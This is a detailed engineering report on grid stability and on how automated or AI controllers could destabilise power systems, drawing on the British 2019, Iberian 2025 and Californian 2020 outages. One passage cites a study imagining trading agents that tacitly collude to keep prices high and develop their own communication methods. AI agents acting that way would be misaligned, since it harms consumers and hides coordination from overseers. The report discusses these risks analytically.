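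Elia used reinforcement learning to train a group of simulated companies, which received data on the national imbalance two minutes late and earned money by deviating in the direction that reduced it. The companies could not communicate with each other. Elia used the simulation to compare how its two candidate price formulas affected oscillations within a quarter-hour. But the simulated companies responded directly to the imbalance, whereas real Belgian companies also receive a price every minute.

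Learning controllers could also help an operator publish a more accurate price. *Predicting and Publishing Accurate Imbalance Prices Using MCTS* (2024) describes a program that searches through possible prices and predicts how a group of virtual batteries, controlled by reinforcement learning, would respond to each. Compared with Belgium's current method, it made the published price 20.4% more accurate under ideal conditions and 12.8% under more realistic ones. A more accurate price should give batteries fewer reasons to reverse, but these figures don't measure grid stability.

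*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses an imagined smart grid to identify several dangers, including trading agents that follow each other, agents that learn to keep prices high without an explicit agreement, and agents that develop their own ways of communicating. The scenarios are useful for deciding what to test, but they provide no estimate of how likely these dangers are. The evidence for herd behaviour is much stronger, because simple controllers have already produced it on the Dutch grid.

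### Random delays

One remedy is to make each device wait for a different length of time. Britain's Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require this of new home and workplace chargers. By default, a charger waits for a random time of up to ten minutes before it starts. The maximum must be remotely adjustable to 30 minutes, and the owner can override the delay.

The rule deals with a simple form of synchronisation. Suppose 500,000 cars are set to start charging at 7 kW each when a cheap overnight price begins. Without delays, demand would jump by 3,500 MW at once. With random delays of up to ten minutes, it would rise by about 350 MW per minute, and with delays of up to 30 minutes, by about 117 MW per minute. Power stations and batteries can match a gradual increase much more easily than a sudden jump.

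Random delays can also reduce overshoot. Suppose the ten battery fleets are made up of many small batteries, each of which waits for a random time before starting and stays off if the published figures show by then that the shortage has ended. If the figures are two minutes late, the results would be as follows.

| Longest random delay | Combined rate of response | Time needed to cover the 500 MW shortage | Surplus after overshoot |
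|---|---|---|---|
| None | Immediate | None | 1,500 MW |
| 10 minutes | 200 MW per minute | 2.5 minutes | 400 MW |
| 30 minutes | 67 MW per minute | 7.5 minutes | 133 MW |

Random delays slow the response. With a 30-minute maximum delay, other reserve has to cover part of the shortage for seven and a half minutes. Devices that wait a random time also can't help stop a sudden fall in frequency, because reserve has only seconds to act. Batteries that provide the fastest reserve avoid overshoot by measuring the frequency themselves and adjusting their output in proportion to how far it is from its normal level. They therefore don't depend on figures that are minutes old, and they ease off as the frequency recovers.

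A delay inside the charger could also slow the rise in demand caused by a faulty AI. If a central program mistakenly sent a start command to all 500,000 chargers, the operator would have several minutes to respond, provided the program could not switch the delays off. But demand would still have risen by the full 3,500 MW at the end of the ten minutes. Reducing that total would require a separate limit on how many megawatts one program can control.

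The delays also have to be independent. If a software error made every charger generate the same "random" number, they would all wait, say, 214 seconds and then start together. Testing a single charger would not reveal this common-cause failure.

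## The British power cut of August 2019: disconnecting some customers to save the rest

On 9 August 2019, identical settings in many small generators helped to cause a power cut across Great Britain. It was the most recent time the country's automatic demand disconnection operated. Relays cut off 1,152,878 customers, who all had power again within 45 minutes. AI played no part in the event, but investigators reconstructed it almost to the millisecond, leaving an unusually detailed record of how a faulty controller, the reserve and the relays behaved.

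### From the lightning strike to the last reconnection

Demand that afternoon was 29 GW and the grid had 210 GVA·s of inertia, both normal for August. The operator, National Grid ESO (now NESO), held 1,022 MW of its fastest reserve to cover the largest loss it was securing the grid against, 1,000 MW. The times and losses below come from ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019).

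| Time after the strike | Event | Generation lost so far | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lightning hits a 400,000-volt line north of London, and switches isolate the line within 0.074 seconds | None | 50.0 Hz |
| Within about 1 second | Small generators (150 MW), Hornsea One wind farm (737 MW), the steam turbine at Little Barford gas power station (244 MW) and more small generators (350 MW) stop supplying power | 1,481 MW | Falling |
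| 25 seconds | Reserve stops the fall | 1,481 MW | 49.1 Hz |
| 45 seconds | Frequency recovers slightly | 1,481 MW | 49.2 Hz |
| 58 seconds | A gas turbine at Little Barford shuts down (210 MW) | 1,691 MW | Falling |
| 76 seconds | Relays disconnect customers | 1,691 MW | 48.8 Hz |
| 85 seconds | Staff shut down Little Barford's other gas turbine (187 MW) | 1,878 MW | Recovering |
| 4 minutes 42 seconds | Frequency returns to normal | 1,878 MW | 50.0 Hz |
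| About 45 minutes | Local networks reconnect the last customers | | 50.0 Hz |

These totals leave out some losses that nobody metered. About 200 MW of generation, net of demand that switched off at the same moment, was lost when the frequency reached 49 Hz. The operator could not trace another 100 MW of losses. Including these, Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) puts the loss before the relays operated at 1,990 MW or more, about twice what the operator had prepared for.

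Some of the reserve also failed to deliver. Ofgem found that the reserve due within ten seconds fell 17% short, while ESO put the shortfall at 11% of the reserve it could check. Ofgem did not think full delivery would have kept every customer connected.

### Why so many generators stopped together

A safety device called loss-of-mains protection shut down the small generators. If a fault isolates a district from the grid, generators there must stop, or they could endanger people working on the local lines. The device is triggered by two signs of isolation: a sudden shift in the timing of the voltage wave, or a frequency that changes too quickly. The lightning caused such a shift, and 150 MW of generation disconnected, as the operator would have expected.

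The next 350 MW disconnected because many older devices had the same limit of 0.125 Hz per second. With 210 GVA·s of inertia, the loss that makes frequency fall at that rate is:

(0.125 × 2 × 210) / 50 = 1.05 GW

Hornsea and the steam turbine had together lost 981 MW, slightly below this figure, and the first group of small generators raised the loss to 1,131 MW, slightly above it. The calculation is only approximate because the rate differs a little from place to place in the first second, but it suggests that the first group may have set off the second.

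British rules required the operator to prepare for one fault at a time. ESO counted the losses of output from Hornsea, Little Barford and the first small generators as three simultaneous events and called the combination extremely rare. E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by government and industry, found only one comparable event in the previous 25 years, in May 2008.

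But all of these losses followed one lightning strike. ESO described the failures at the two large plants as independent of each other, while Ofgem's preliminary view was that the electrical disturbance had also caused Little Barford's failure, in which three sensors gave conflicting speeds for the steam turbine. Ofgem also found that a fault on one pair of circuits in East Yorkshire that afternoon would have removed at least 1,600 MW, again far more than the reserve could cover. A power cut of this kind was therefore probably more likely than the historical record implied.

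### The controller at Hornsea

Hornsea One, a wind farm off the Yorkshire coast, was still under construction. A wind farm can raise the grid's voltage by injecting reactive power, which delivers no energy overall, or lower the voltage by absorbing it. When the lightning reduced the voltage, Hornsea's controls correctly injected reactive power.

They then overshot, much as the Dutch batteries did. The owner, Ørsted, describes the sequence in ESO's *Appendices to the Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019). The wind farm swung from injecting reactive power to absorbing it, back to injecting it, and then to absorbing even more. This pulled the voltage on its cables down from a target of 34,000 volts to about 20,000. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so a turbine needs about 1.7 times the current to maintain its output at that voltage. The turbines' protection systems shut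 them down to prevent damage. Within 0.35 seconds of the strike, the wind farm's output had fallen from 799 MW to 62 MW.

Ørsted had modelled and tested each stage of the wind farm against the grid's technical rules. But some equipment connecting it to the shore was out of service that day, which weakened its internal network. Simulations had predicted a control problem at the full planned output of 1,200 MW, but not at 799 MW. Ofgem found that Ørsted had not discussed the prediction with the operator, which had relied heavily on Ørsted's own certification. The manufacturer had prepared a software update, and Ørsted planned to install it a few days later.

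Ten minutes before the lightning, a 2% change in voltage had made the wind farm's controls oscillate, but the oscillation died away and the wind farm kept running. Ørsted identified this warning only during the investigation.

A controller that has learned from data could fail in the same way under a combination of conditions that its tests had missed, such as high output, a weakened network and a sudden dip in voltage. Hornsea's manufacturer knew enough about its control system to have a remedy ready, and Ørsted installed it the next day. A neural network might be harder to repair, because engineers might not be able to trace its error so quickly or confirm that retraining had removed it. With either kind of controller, a monitor that reported unusual oscillations could have given the operator a reason to reduce the wind farm's output until someone understood them.

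### How the relays work

The companies that run Britain's local networks install the disconnection relays in their substations. Each relay measures the frequency of the voltage at its own substation and, if it falls below the relay's setting, opens a switch to disconnect the lines beyond it. Because frequency is nearly the same across the country, relays hundreds of kilometres apart can act at almost the same time without a central computer, which could fail, lose its connection or receive false data. On 9 August the frequency rose back above 48.8 Hz within 0.2 seconds of the disconnection.

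In 2019 the scheme had nine stages. E3C gives these settings for England and Wales:

| Frequency | Share of demand to disconnect | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 48.80 Hz | 5% | 5% |
| 48.75 Hz | 5% | 10% |
| 48.70 Hz | 10% | 20% |
| 48.60 Hz | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| 48.50 Hz | 7.5% | 35% |
| 48.40 Hz | 7.5% | 42.5% |
| 48.20 Hz | 7.5% | 50% |
| 48.00 Hz | 5% | 55% |
| 47.80 Hz | 5% | 60% |

In Scotland, disconnection starts at 48.6 Hz in the north and 48.5 Hz in the south, and can reach a total of 40% of demand. The frequency did not fall that low on 9 August, but one Scottish company disconnected 22 MW because of a wrong setting.

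Each stage operates only if the earlier ones have failed to stop the fall in frequency, but the stages are close together. On 9 August the frequency came within about 0.05 Hz of the second stage. Before 2007 the last stage was at 47.0 Hz. Engineers raised it because they feared the lower stages would act too late to prevent a collapse.

Relays disconnect a substation whether it supplies a hospital or a street of houses. Local network companies decide in advance which substations are in the first stage of disconnection, a choice that also arises in planned outages. On 9 August the first stage included two hospitals, whose backup generators started, and Newcastle airport, which lost its grid supply for 18 minutes.

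Restoring demand too early can make the frequency fall again, so local companies must wait for the operator's instruction before reconnecting customers. Two networks in the east and south-east of England reconnected customers without that instruction because of how their owner had configured its systems, but the grid still recovered.

### How much relief the first stage gave

| | Power | Share of the 29 GW demand |
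|---|---|---|
| 5% of demand that afternoon | 1,450 MW | 5% |
| Demand disconnected, according to ESO | 931 MW | 3.2% |
| Estimated relief to the national grid | 350 MW | 1.2% |

The first row slightly overstates the target, because the first stage does not apply in Scotland. Ofgem reports that 892 MW of demand was disconnected, which it puts at about 4% of the total. That implies a total of about 22 GW, so Ofgem must have used a smaller base than ESO's 29 GW.

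Part of the shortfall did little harm. Some relays did not operate because the frequency barely reached 48.8 Hz, and the rules allow them a small margin of error. They would have operated if the frequency had fallen slightly further. Companies also allocate substations to the stages using winter peak demand, so disconnecting one on a summer afternoon may remove less demand.

The difference between 931 MW and 350 MW is more serious. The most likely explanation is that the relays disconnected local solar panels, wind turbines and other small generators along with the customers. Suppose a district uses 100 MW, of which local generators supply 60 MW and the national grid supplies 40 MW. Disconnecting the district cuts off 100 MW of demand but reduces the load on the grid by only 40 MW. If the local generators were producing 120 MW, as they might on a sunny afternoon, the district would be exporting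 20 MW, and disconnecting it would make the national shortage worse.

Nobody measured this loss directly. ESO inferred it by adjusting a simulation until the simulated frequency matched the recorded one. Some of the generators may have stopped for other reasons, but most local network companies recorded generation only every half-hour, which was not often enough to settle the question. Ofgem established that the relays had disconnected some providers of reserve, so they could not help the grid recover.

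The 350 MW of relief was still enough, even though Little Barford's second gas turbine shut down nine seconds after the relays operated and offset 187 MW of it. The operator then called on another 1,240 MW of generation and reserve to bring the frequency back to normal. *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?*, a commentary from the British energy research centre UKERC, suggests that disconnecting customers arguably saved the system from complete collapse.

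A larger emergency would have triggered later stages. If local generation had reduced the effect of all nine stages in the same proportion, together they would have cut demand on the grid by about 23% instead of 60%. The real figure would depend on the weather and the time of day. In April 2025 the same kind of defence failed to prevent a blackout in Spain and Portugal.

### Trains that stopped with the power still on

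The relays kept the power on for about 97% of demand, but the disruption spread beyond the districts they disconnected. About 60 trains on the Thameslink and Great Northern routes around London shut down although their overhead lines still had power. Their software switched off the motors when the frequency fell below 49 Hz. According to the technical specification from Siemens, which built the trains, they should have kept running for short periods at frequencies down to 48.5 Hz.

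Drivers restarted 27 of the trains themselves. The other 30 or so (22 by Ofgem's count) had newer software that no longer let drivers do this, so each had to wait for a technician with a laptop. The stranded trains blocked others, and London's King's Cross and St Pancras stations closed for several hours. Railway companies cancelled 371 trains, cut short 220 and reported delays to 873.

Safety systems also shut down an oil refinery, which took several weeks to return to full operation. A water company's pumps failed to switch to backup power automatically, and about 3,000 customers had low water pressure.

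The relays could not have prevented the train failures, because the trains reacted at 49 Hz and the relays do not act until 48.8 Hz. Disconnecting customers in one district also does not protect equipment elsewhere from a fall in frequency that has already happened. The number of customers without power was therefore a poor measure of the harm. A cap on how many megawatts an AI controls would also fail to protect trains like these if engineers chose it only to prevent a national collapse. The cap would have to be small enough to keep the frequency above 49 Hz.

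### What changed afterwards

Ørsted corrected the fault at Hornsea with a software update. RWE, the owner of Little Barford, changed how the plant handles conflicting speed readings and steam pressure, although nobody established why the sensors had disagreed. Ørsted and RWE each paid £4.5 million into a fund for energy consumers, and the two networks that had reconnected customers early paid £1.5 million between them. Siemens began work on software to let the trains restart by themselves once the frequency recovered.

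The operator had already started a programme to change the small generators' protection, and both Ofgem and E3C asked for a review of its timetable. The new limit is 1 Hz per second, eight times the old one. With the 210 GVA·s of inertia on 9 August, a sudden loss of 8.4 GW would be needed to reach the new limit. At NESO's new minimum of 102 GVA·s, generators with the old setting would disconnect after a loss of only 510 MW, so the grid could hardly run with that little inertia unless most of them had the new setting. Bell warns that local disturbances might still trigger the protection.

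In 2021 the operator also began publishing regular reports that compare the cost of extra reserve with the risk of large frequency deviations. Bell wants further steps to make sure companies have reliable control software and manage updates to it properly. The 2019 software problems at Hornsea and on the trains would each justify such steps.

Progress on the relays is harder to establish. In January 2020 E3C called for a fundamental review of the scheme. Six years later, Bell was still asking NESO to publish what the latest review had found and whether anyone had carried out its recommendations. He also recommended an update during 2026 that would test the scheme against a wide range of future conditions. National Grid Electricity Distribution, one of the local network companies, has proposed to a NESO forum that disconnection be moved from large substations to lower-voltage parts of the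 network. Companies could then disconnect smaller areas, keep essential services connected and cut off fewer local generators.

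## The Iberian blackout of April 2025: when the limits did not hold

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power from the grid. When the frequency fell, relays cut off customers in stages, as they had in Britain in 2019, but this time the grid still collapsed. The failure began with excess voltage, but the relays are designed to correct a shortage of power. Investigators did not name AI as a cause.

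The blackout cut off 25,638 MW of demand in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Rouco said in a conference lecture that about 60 million people lost power. Meyer-Tien reports in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that restoration ended at 00:22 the next morning in Portugal and at 04:00 in Spain. The Spanish government reports that 99.95% of Spanish demand had been restored by 07:00.

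ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators, led by engineers from Austria and Hungary. ENTSO-E's summary of the panel's findings, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), calls the blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first of its kind. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had a member on the panel and published its own report. The Spanish government ran a separate inquiry.

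### Why low demand raises voltage

Voltage rises where a grid has too much reactive power. Every power line produces some reactive power while it is switched on, and absorbs more of it as it carries more current. The amount it absorbs is roughly:

reactive power absorbed = X × (P / V)²

Here X is the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current) in ohms, P is the power it carries in megawatts, and V is the voltage in thousands of volts. The result is in megavars (Mvar), the unit of reactive power. Suppose a 100-kilometre line at 400,000 volts has a reactance of 30 ohms and always produces about 60 Mvar. When it carries 800 MW, it absorbs 120 Mvar, so it removes a net 60 Mvar from the grid and lowers the voltage. When it carries 400 MW, it absorbs only 30 Mvar, so it adds a net 30 Mvar and raises the voltage.

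Spanish demand at 12:30 was 25,184 MW, a little over half the record, so many lines were lightly loaded. Red Eléctrica could lower the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. But each reactor was either fully on or fully off, and staff switched them by hand.

Conventional power stations were supposed to absorb more reactive power as the voltage rose. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), some did not do so as required. The rules did not specify how they should respond to rapid changes, and stations faced no penalty for failing to comply. One station that was due to control voltage in the south-west had also broken down the evening before the blackout. The Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025) records that Red Eléctrica scheduled a replacement to control voltage in Andalusia only until 2 a.m.

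Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less, and so did the lines carrying their power.

Spain's voltage limit also left little margin before power plants could disconnect. Spain allows up to 435,000 volts on its 400,000-volt network, compared with 420,000 in Portugal. Meyer-Tien reports that generators could disconnect at 435,000 or 440,000 volts.

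### Oscillations and their cure

At 12:03, frequency, voltage and power flows across the peninsula began to swing up and down every 1.7 seconds. The oscillation lasted nearly five minutes, and at some substations the voltage swung by more than 30,000 volts. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) traces it to a solar plant in Badajoz, probably with a fault in its internal controls. At 12:19 a slower oscillation began, in which the Iberian grid swung against central Europe's every five seconds.

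Staff followed a procedure agreed with the French operator, RTE. They connected lines that had been out of use, reduced scheduled exports to France from 2,300 MW to 1,000 MW, and arranged a smaller cut in exports to Portugal. They also set the direct-current (DC) link with France to export a constant 1,000 MW. These measures stopped the oscillations, which could have split the grid if they had grown. But the grid now had more lines, many of them carrying less power, so the voltage rose.

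The oscillations had also repeatedly pulled the voltage too low, so staff had disconnected several shunt reactors. They reconnected some between 12:26 and 12:28. At 12:32 about 58% of the country's shunt reactor capacity was in use, and staff did not have time to connect the rest. Red Eléctrica had also called on a gas-fired station in the south to help control the voltage, but it could not be ready before 14:00.

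### The final two minutes

From 12:32 the voltage climbed steadily across Spain. At the Olmedilla substation, it rose from 413,000 to 428,000 volts in 57 seconds. The timeline below takes its figures for the three largest losses of generation from ENTSO-E, and most other details from the Spanish government's report.

| Time | Event | Power or frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:55 | Small generators across Spain stop supplying power | 525 MW lost |
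| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada disconnects wind and solar plants | 355 MW lost |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW lost |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW lost |
| 12:33:19.6 | Imports from France peak, and Iberia falls out of step with Europe | 3,807 MW imported |
| 12:33:20.2 | Relays begin to disconnect pumps at hydroelectric plants | 49.5 Hz |
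| 12:33:20.5 | The last line to Morocco opens | 49.3 Hz |
| 12:33:20.6–12:33:22.0 | Frequency passes all six stages of customer disconnection | 49.0 to 48.0 Hz |
| 12:33:21.5 | The last alternating-current line to France opens | 48.5 Hz |
| 12:33:24 | The DC link to France stops, and the grid collapses | |

The loss of generation in Granada was small. Britain's grid operator held reserve in 2019 for a loss almost three times as large. The Spanish frequency recovered in about three seconds. But the plants had been absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power, and when they disconnected, the voltage at the substation rose from below 418,000 to 424,000 volts. As more plants disconnected, less reactive power was absorbed and the voltage rose further. Soon after 12:33:18 it exceeded the level that plants had to withstand, and a chain reaction followed.

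Red Eléctrica counts 12 successive failures, whereas operators normally prepare for one or sometimes two. As with the British lightning strike, many of the failures were not independent, because the high voltage that shut down one plant could shut down others.

### Why disconnecting customers did not help

Red Eléctrica found that the relays on its own network operated correctly. They disconnected more than 2,000 MW of pumps and about 1,400 MW of large industrial customers. When it published its report, it did not have enough data to check the relays on local networks, so it could not establish how much demand they had disconnected.

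In Britain most of the remaining generators kept running, so a modest reduction in demand was enough. In Spain, high voltage kept shutting down generators, so the shortage grew even as the relays cut demand. After the last stage, the fall in frequency slowed sharply for about half a second, according to the Government of Spain, and then sped up again, possibly because more generators had disconnected.

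Disconnecting customers also raised the voltage. Suppose the line in the earlier example carries 800 MW to a city and relays disconnect half of the city's demand. The line changes from removing 60 Mvar of reactive power to adding 30 Mvar, and any reactive power that the customers' equipment was absorbing now stays on the grid. The higher voltage can shut down more generators, which lowers the frequency and triggers the next stage of disconnection. According to Red Eléctrica, the disconnections spread the voltage problem from the south to the northern half of the country.

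The relays probably did not change the outcome. Iberia had fallen out of step with the rest of Europe before they began to act, and Red Eléctrica considered that the grid could no longer be saved by then. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept Iberia in step.

The blackout is therefore evidence that a limit designed for a shortage of power may not contain excess voltage. It is weaker evidence that such a limit can turn a survivable event into a blackout, although this is possible because disconnection raises voltage. A limit on this kind of failure would have to respond to voltage, for example by connecting reactors automatically when the voltage rises too fast. The panel recommended modernising the automatic defences to deal with rapid voltage changes.

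### Why the boundary with France held

As Spanish plants shut down, power flowed in from France to replace them. Two grids joined by alternating-current lines can exchange power steadily only while their generators turn in step. The Iberian generators slowed and fell out of step, and in 0.9 seconds Spain went from importing 3,807 MW to exporting 5,587 MW. Protection equipment on the border lines detected these swings and disconnected the lines. The disturbance briefly affected a small area of south-west France but caused no significant disruption in the rest of Europe.

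This protection only had to detect that the two grids were out of step, whatever the cause, and open a few lines whose locations engineers already knew. It did not have to restore the balance of either grid. The European grid was also large enough to keep running without Iberia.

Separating parts of the grid within Spain would have been much harder. Red Eléctrica explains that the network has too many interconnections, and that engineers can't coordinate its overvoltage protection well enough to isolate such a fault. They would not know in advance which substations would disconnect, or whether supply and demand would still match in the rest of the grid. To split a grid deliberately, engineers need to have chosen and tested the boundaries beforehand.

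The boundary protected France but could not prevent the blackout in Spain, and the DC link added to the Spanish shortage. The link was set to export 1,000 MW regardless of frequency, so it kept exporting for 2.4 seconds after the other French lines had opened. Red Eléctrica says RTE had declined to activate frequency control when the companies designed the link. The Olive Press (2026) reports that the panel also thought the management of the French links could have made the grid's behaviour worse.

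The blackout did not spread through the DC cable to the Balearic Islands, which were importing 96.5 MW from the mainland. When the cable stopped, frequency on the islands fell to about 49.0 Hz, but local generators replaced the missing power and no customers lost supply.

### Was AI involved?

In *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the blackout as a failure of industrial AI. They write that the grid was highly digitalised "with extensive AI integration", and that AI systems for forecasting and stability gave no early warning.

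The paper does not name any such system or say who was using it. Its introduction cites a 2022 article as the source for the 2025 blackout. The paper also says that a loss of about 15 GW in five seconds triggered the event. FAU (2025), a university note written soon after the blackout, attributes that figure to the Spanish prime minister. The later investigations describe a different beginning, in which the voltage rose first and the largest plants to disconnect removed about 2 GW over 20 seconds. The much greater losses came after the cascade had begun.

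The official findings do not support the claim about AI. ENTSO-E's summary lists the causes as oscillations, gaps in voltage control, differences in how plants and networks regulated voltage, and generators that rapidly reduced output or disconnected. Neither the summary nor Red Eléctrica's report mentions AI. Even if machine learning produced some of that day's forecasts, ENTSO-E does not list forecasting errors as a cause. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* names a lack of automation as a factor, which fits the finding that staff had to switch reactors by hand.

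The suspected control fault at the solar plant in Badajoz was the closest thing to a software failure. Red Eléctrica asked the plant's owner to explain it and did not suggest that AI was responsible. Conventional controls can oscillate without AI, as they did at Hornsea in 2019.

Part of Xiao and colleagues' argument, that incomplete measurements can hide an emerging failure, still applies. Red Eléctrica could not observe the output of generators smaller than 1 MW, and it estimates that nearly 700 MW of this output disappeared after the second oscillation. It also found during its investigation that a faint version of the first oscillation had been present since 10:30. Better monitoring, with or without AI, might have led operators to the solar plant an hour and a half before the large oscillation began, though that would not necessarily have warned them of a blackout.

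### A balancing AI that ignores voltage

Spain's market rules had already led to the kind of mistake such an AI could make. To reduce exports, Red Eléctrica had to reduce generation by the same amount. The balancing market treated the country as a single point and selected the cheapest offers, mostly from solar plants in the south. Turning these plants down reduced both the reactive power they absorbed and the load on long lines towards France.

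Suppose an AI has to reduce generation by 400 MW, and its designers judge it by cost, frequency and line loading. It chooses southern solar plants that absorb 0.2 Mvar for each megawatt they produce, so the grid loses 80 Mvar of absorption. If their power travelled 600 kilometres along lines like the one in the earlier example, and the flow fell from 800 to 400 MW, the lines would add another 540 Mvar. The total of 620 Mvar is nearly four times what the grid lost in Granada. On a real network the power would spread over many lines, so the effect would be smaller.

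A gas-fired station 100 kilometres from the border might cost more to turn down. But doing so would change the reactive power on the lines by only 90 Mvar, and the station could offset some of that by adjusting how much it absorbs.

The AI would have done well by its designers' measures, because supply would have matched demand, the cost would have been low, and every line would have been further from an overload. A filter that checked only line flows would have approved the action. Training in the RTE competitions would not have prepared an agent for the problem either, because the simulator controls voltage for the agent.

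Speed could make the error worse, because solar plants can change their output within seconds. Spanish rules let newer plants complete a scheduled change in 100 to 120 seconds, and Red Eléctrica wants to extend this to ten minutes because rapid changes strain the grid. An AI that kept adjusting hundreds of plants as prices moved could change the voltage faster than staff could switch reactors.

A cap on the AI's megawatts might not prevent this. A cap chosen to protect frequency could easily allow changes larger than the 355 MW lost in Granada. Engineers would also need to limit the change in reactive power in each area, or require the AI to check the predicted voltage before it acts. With that prediction, an AI could do better than the Spanish market did by choosing a slightly more expensive plant whose reduction would affect voltage less.

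### Reforms and disputes

On 12 June 2025 Spain changed its operating rules to let renewable plants help control voltage, which the law had previously prevented, according to a statement by industry associations in Strategic Energy. The Spanish government reported that Red Eléctrica had applied stricter security standards since the blackout.

Red Eléctrica recommended further changes, including equipment that adjusts reactive power continuously, more measuring devices, and frequency control on DC links. ENTSO-E says the technology needed to carry out its own panel's recommendations already exists. In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that another ENTSO-E investigation had also blamed excess voltage, this time for a blackout in North Macedonia.

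Red Eléctrica and the power companies disagree about who was at fault. Red Eléctrica says that several plants disconnected improperly. The voltage on its side of the Granada transformer was within the legal limits, so it infers that the plants' owners let the voltage on their side rise too far. It also says that most conventional stations with voltage-control duties absorbed too little reactive power.

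The government's committee agreed with part of this. It found that some plants disconnected too early and some produced reactive power when they should have absorbed it, according to Balkan Green Energy News. But it also held Red Eléctrica responsible for failing to schedule the right mix of power stations, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. Red Eléctrica disputes this and again denied any wrongdoing after the European panel's final report, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

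The European panel left liability to national authorities, but it found that many plants' protection settings either broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Better enforcement alone might not be enough, because the rules themselves let the operator run the grid at 435,000 volts, with almost no margin before plants began to disconnect. The grid could have been vulnerable even if every company had complied.

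## Planned outages in California in 2020 and Texas in 2021: who is cut off

In Britain and Iberia, relays disconnected customers within seconds, so nobody could choose on the day whom to cut off. When a shortage builds up over minutes or hours, an operator can order planned outages. The operator tells local network companies how many megawatts to cut, and they switch off groups of customers, ideally in rotation so that nobody is without power for long. California did this in August 2020 and Texas in February 2021. AI did not cause either shortage, but in California planning software approved a schedule that the grid could not supply. Of these power cuts, California's is the closest example of a wrong balancing calculation cutting off customers.

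### How California's software hid a shortage

CAISO, California's grid operator, plans each day's electricity supply the day before. Suppliers state how much power they want to buy for their customers, other companies bid for exports, and a market program matches these bids with offers from power stations. CAISO then replaces the suppliers' figures with its own demand forecast and checks whether the plan is feasible.

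The official account is the *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (2020) by CAISO, California's utility regulator (CPUC) and its energy commission (CEC). On 14 August, during a one-in-35-year heatwave, demand peaked at 46,802 MW, which was 3,386 MW more than suppliers had scheduled. The next day they scheduled 3,434 MW too little. CAISO's own forecast was 825 MW too low on the first day and 559 MW too high on the second, so its forecasting errors do not explain the shortfalls. Suppliers had no obligation to schedule all the demand they expected. UCAN, a consumer group, argued in testimony to the regulator that some suppliers also forecast badly because the large utilities gave them smart-meter data too late.

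Because so little demand was scheduled, California appeared to have spare power, and the market program approved exports. Financial traders made the surplus look larger. They can offer power in this market without owning a power station, then settle the price difference in cash the next day.

CAISO's check should have exposed the shortage, because it removed the traders' offers and used the higher forecast. The checking program worked in two passes. Suppose California has 45,000 MW of supply, forecast demand of 44,000 MW and 3,000 MW of planned exports, so the plan is 2,000 MW short. The first pass would cut the lowest-priority exports by 2,000 MW. The second pass, which was meant to calculate prices, could leave the exports uncut and accept a plan in which supply did not equal demand.

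CAISO originally took its schedules from the first pass. A 2014 update switched its market programs to the second pass so that schedules and prices would agree. This was useful elsewhere in the market, but in this check it left impossible exports in the plan. The flaw mattered only when power was scarce, so years of normal operation would have given little sign of it. A simple comparison of planned supply with forecast demand plus exports would have revealed the problem without a second forecast or any AI.

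How much the flaw contributed is uncertain. In CAISO's *Report on system and market conditions, issues and performance* (2020), the operator's independent market monitor agreed that the outages had no single cause. About 2,900 MW of exports to the south-west were scheduled on the two evenings, and CAISO cut only about 90 MW of exports on the first day and 30 MW on the second. But during the first outage it also received an average of 1,346 MW from its neighbours through a shared real-time market, much of it from the same region. If CAISO had cut more exports, those neighbours might have sent less back.

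California's neighbours were short of power too. WECC's *August 2020 Heatwave Event Analysis Report* (2021), from the body that oversees grid reliability in western North America, describes day-ahead demand forecasts that were too low across the region. Some operators' temperature forecasts were off by up to 9°F, and one operator estimated that each degree changed its demand by 120 to 200 MW. Forecast errors in several states at once can leave neighbouring grids with no spare power to share.

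On 5 September, CAISO stopped using the second pass in this check. Its market monitor thought that this and a related change played a key role in improving supply during another heatwave that weekend.

### A 20-minute emergency and a 90-minute outage

On the evening of 14 August, solar output fell faster than demand. By 6:38 p.m. CAISO could no longer keep the required reserve, about 6% of demand, and it ordered local companies to cut 1,000 MW in two steps. Supply still matched demand, but CAISO ordered the cuts to restore the reserve because another large failure could have caused uncontrolled outages across the western grid.

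The next day, wind output dropped by 1,200 MW in an hour. A gas-fired station then reduced its output by 248 MW because the company that scheduled it had sent a mistaken instruction. CAISO ordered a cut of 500 MW and cancelled it 20 minutes later.

| Company | Customers, 14 August | Power cut | Duration | Customers, 15 August | Power cut | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) | 300,600 | 588 MW | About 150 minutes | 234,000 | 459 MW | About 90 minutes |
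| Southern California Edison | 132,000 | 400 MW | 63 minutes | 70,000 | 200 MW | 8 minutes |
| San Diego Gas & Electric | 59,000 | 84 MW | About 15–60 minutes | 17,000 | 39 MW | About 15–60 minutes |
| Total | 491,600 | 1,072 MW | 15–150 minutes | 321,000 | 698 MW | 8–90 minutes |

After the emergency ended, PG&E's customers waited longest for their power to return because field staff had to operate switches by hand. The company used this procedure because its usual one for rotating outages needed more than ten minutes' notice, and it received less. A sudden failure of a balancing AI might give companies even less notice.

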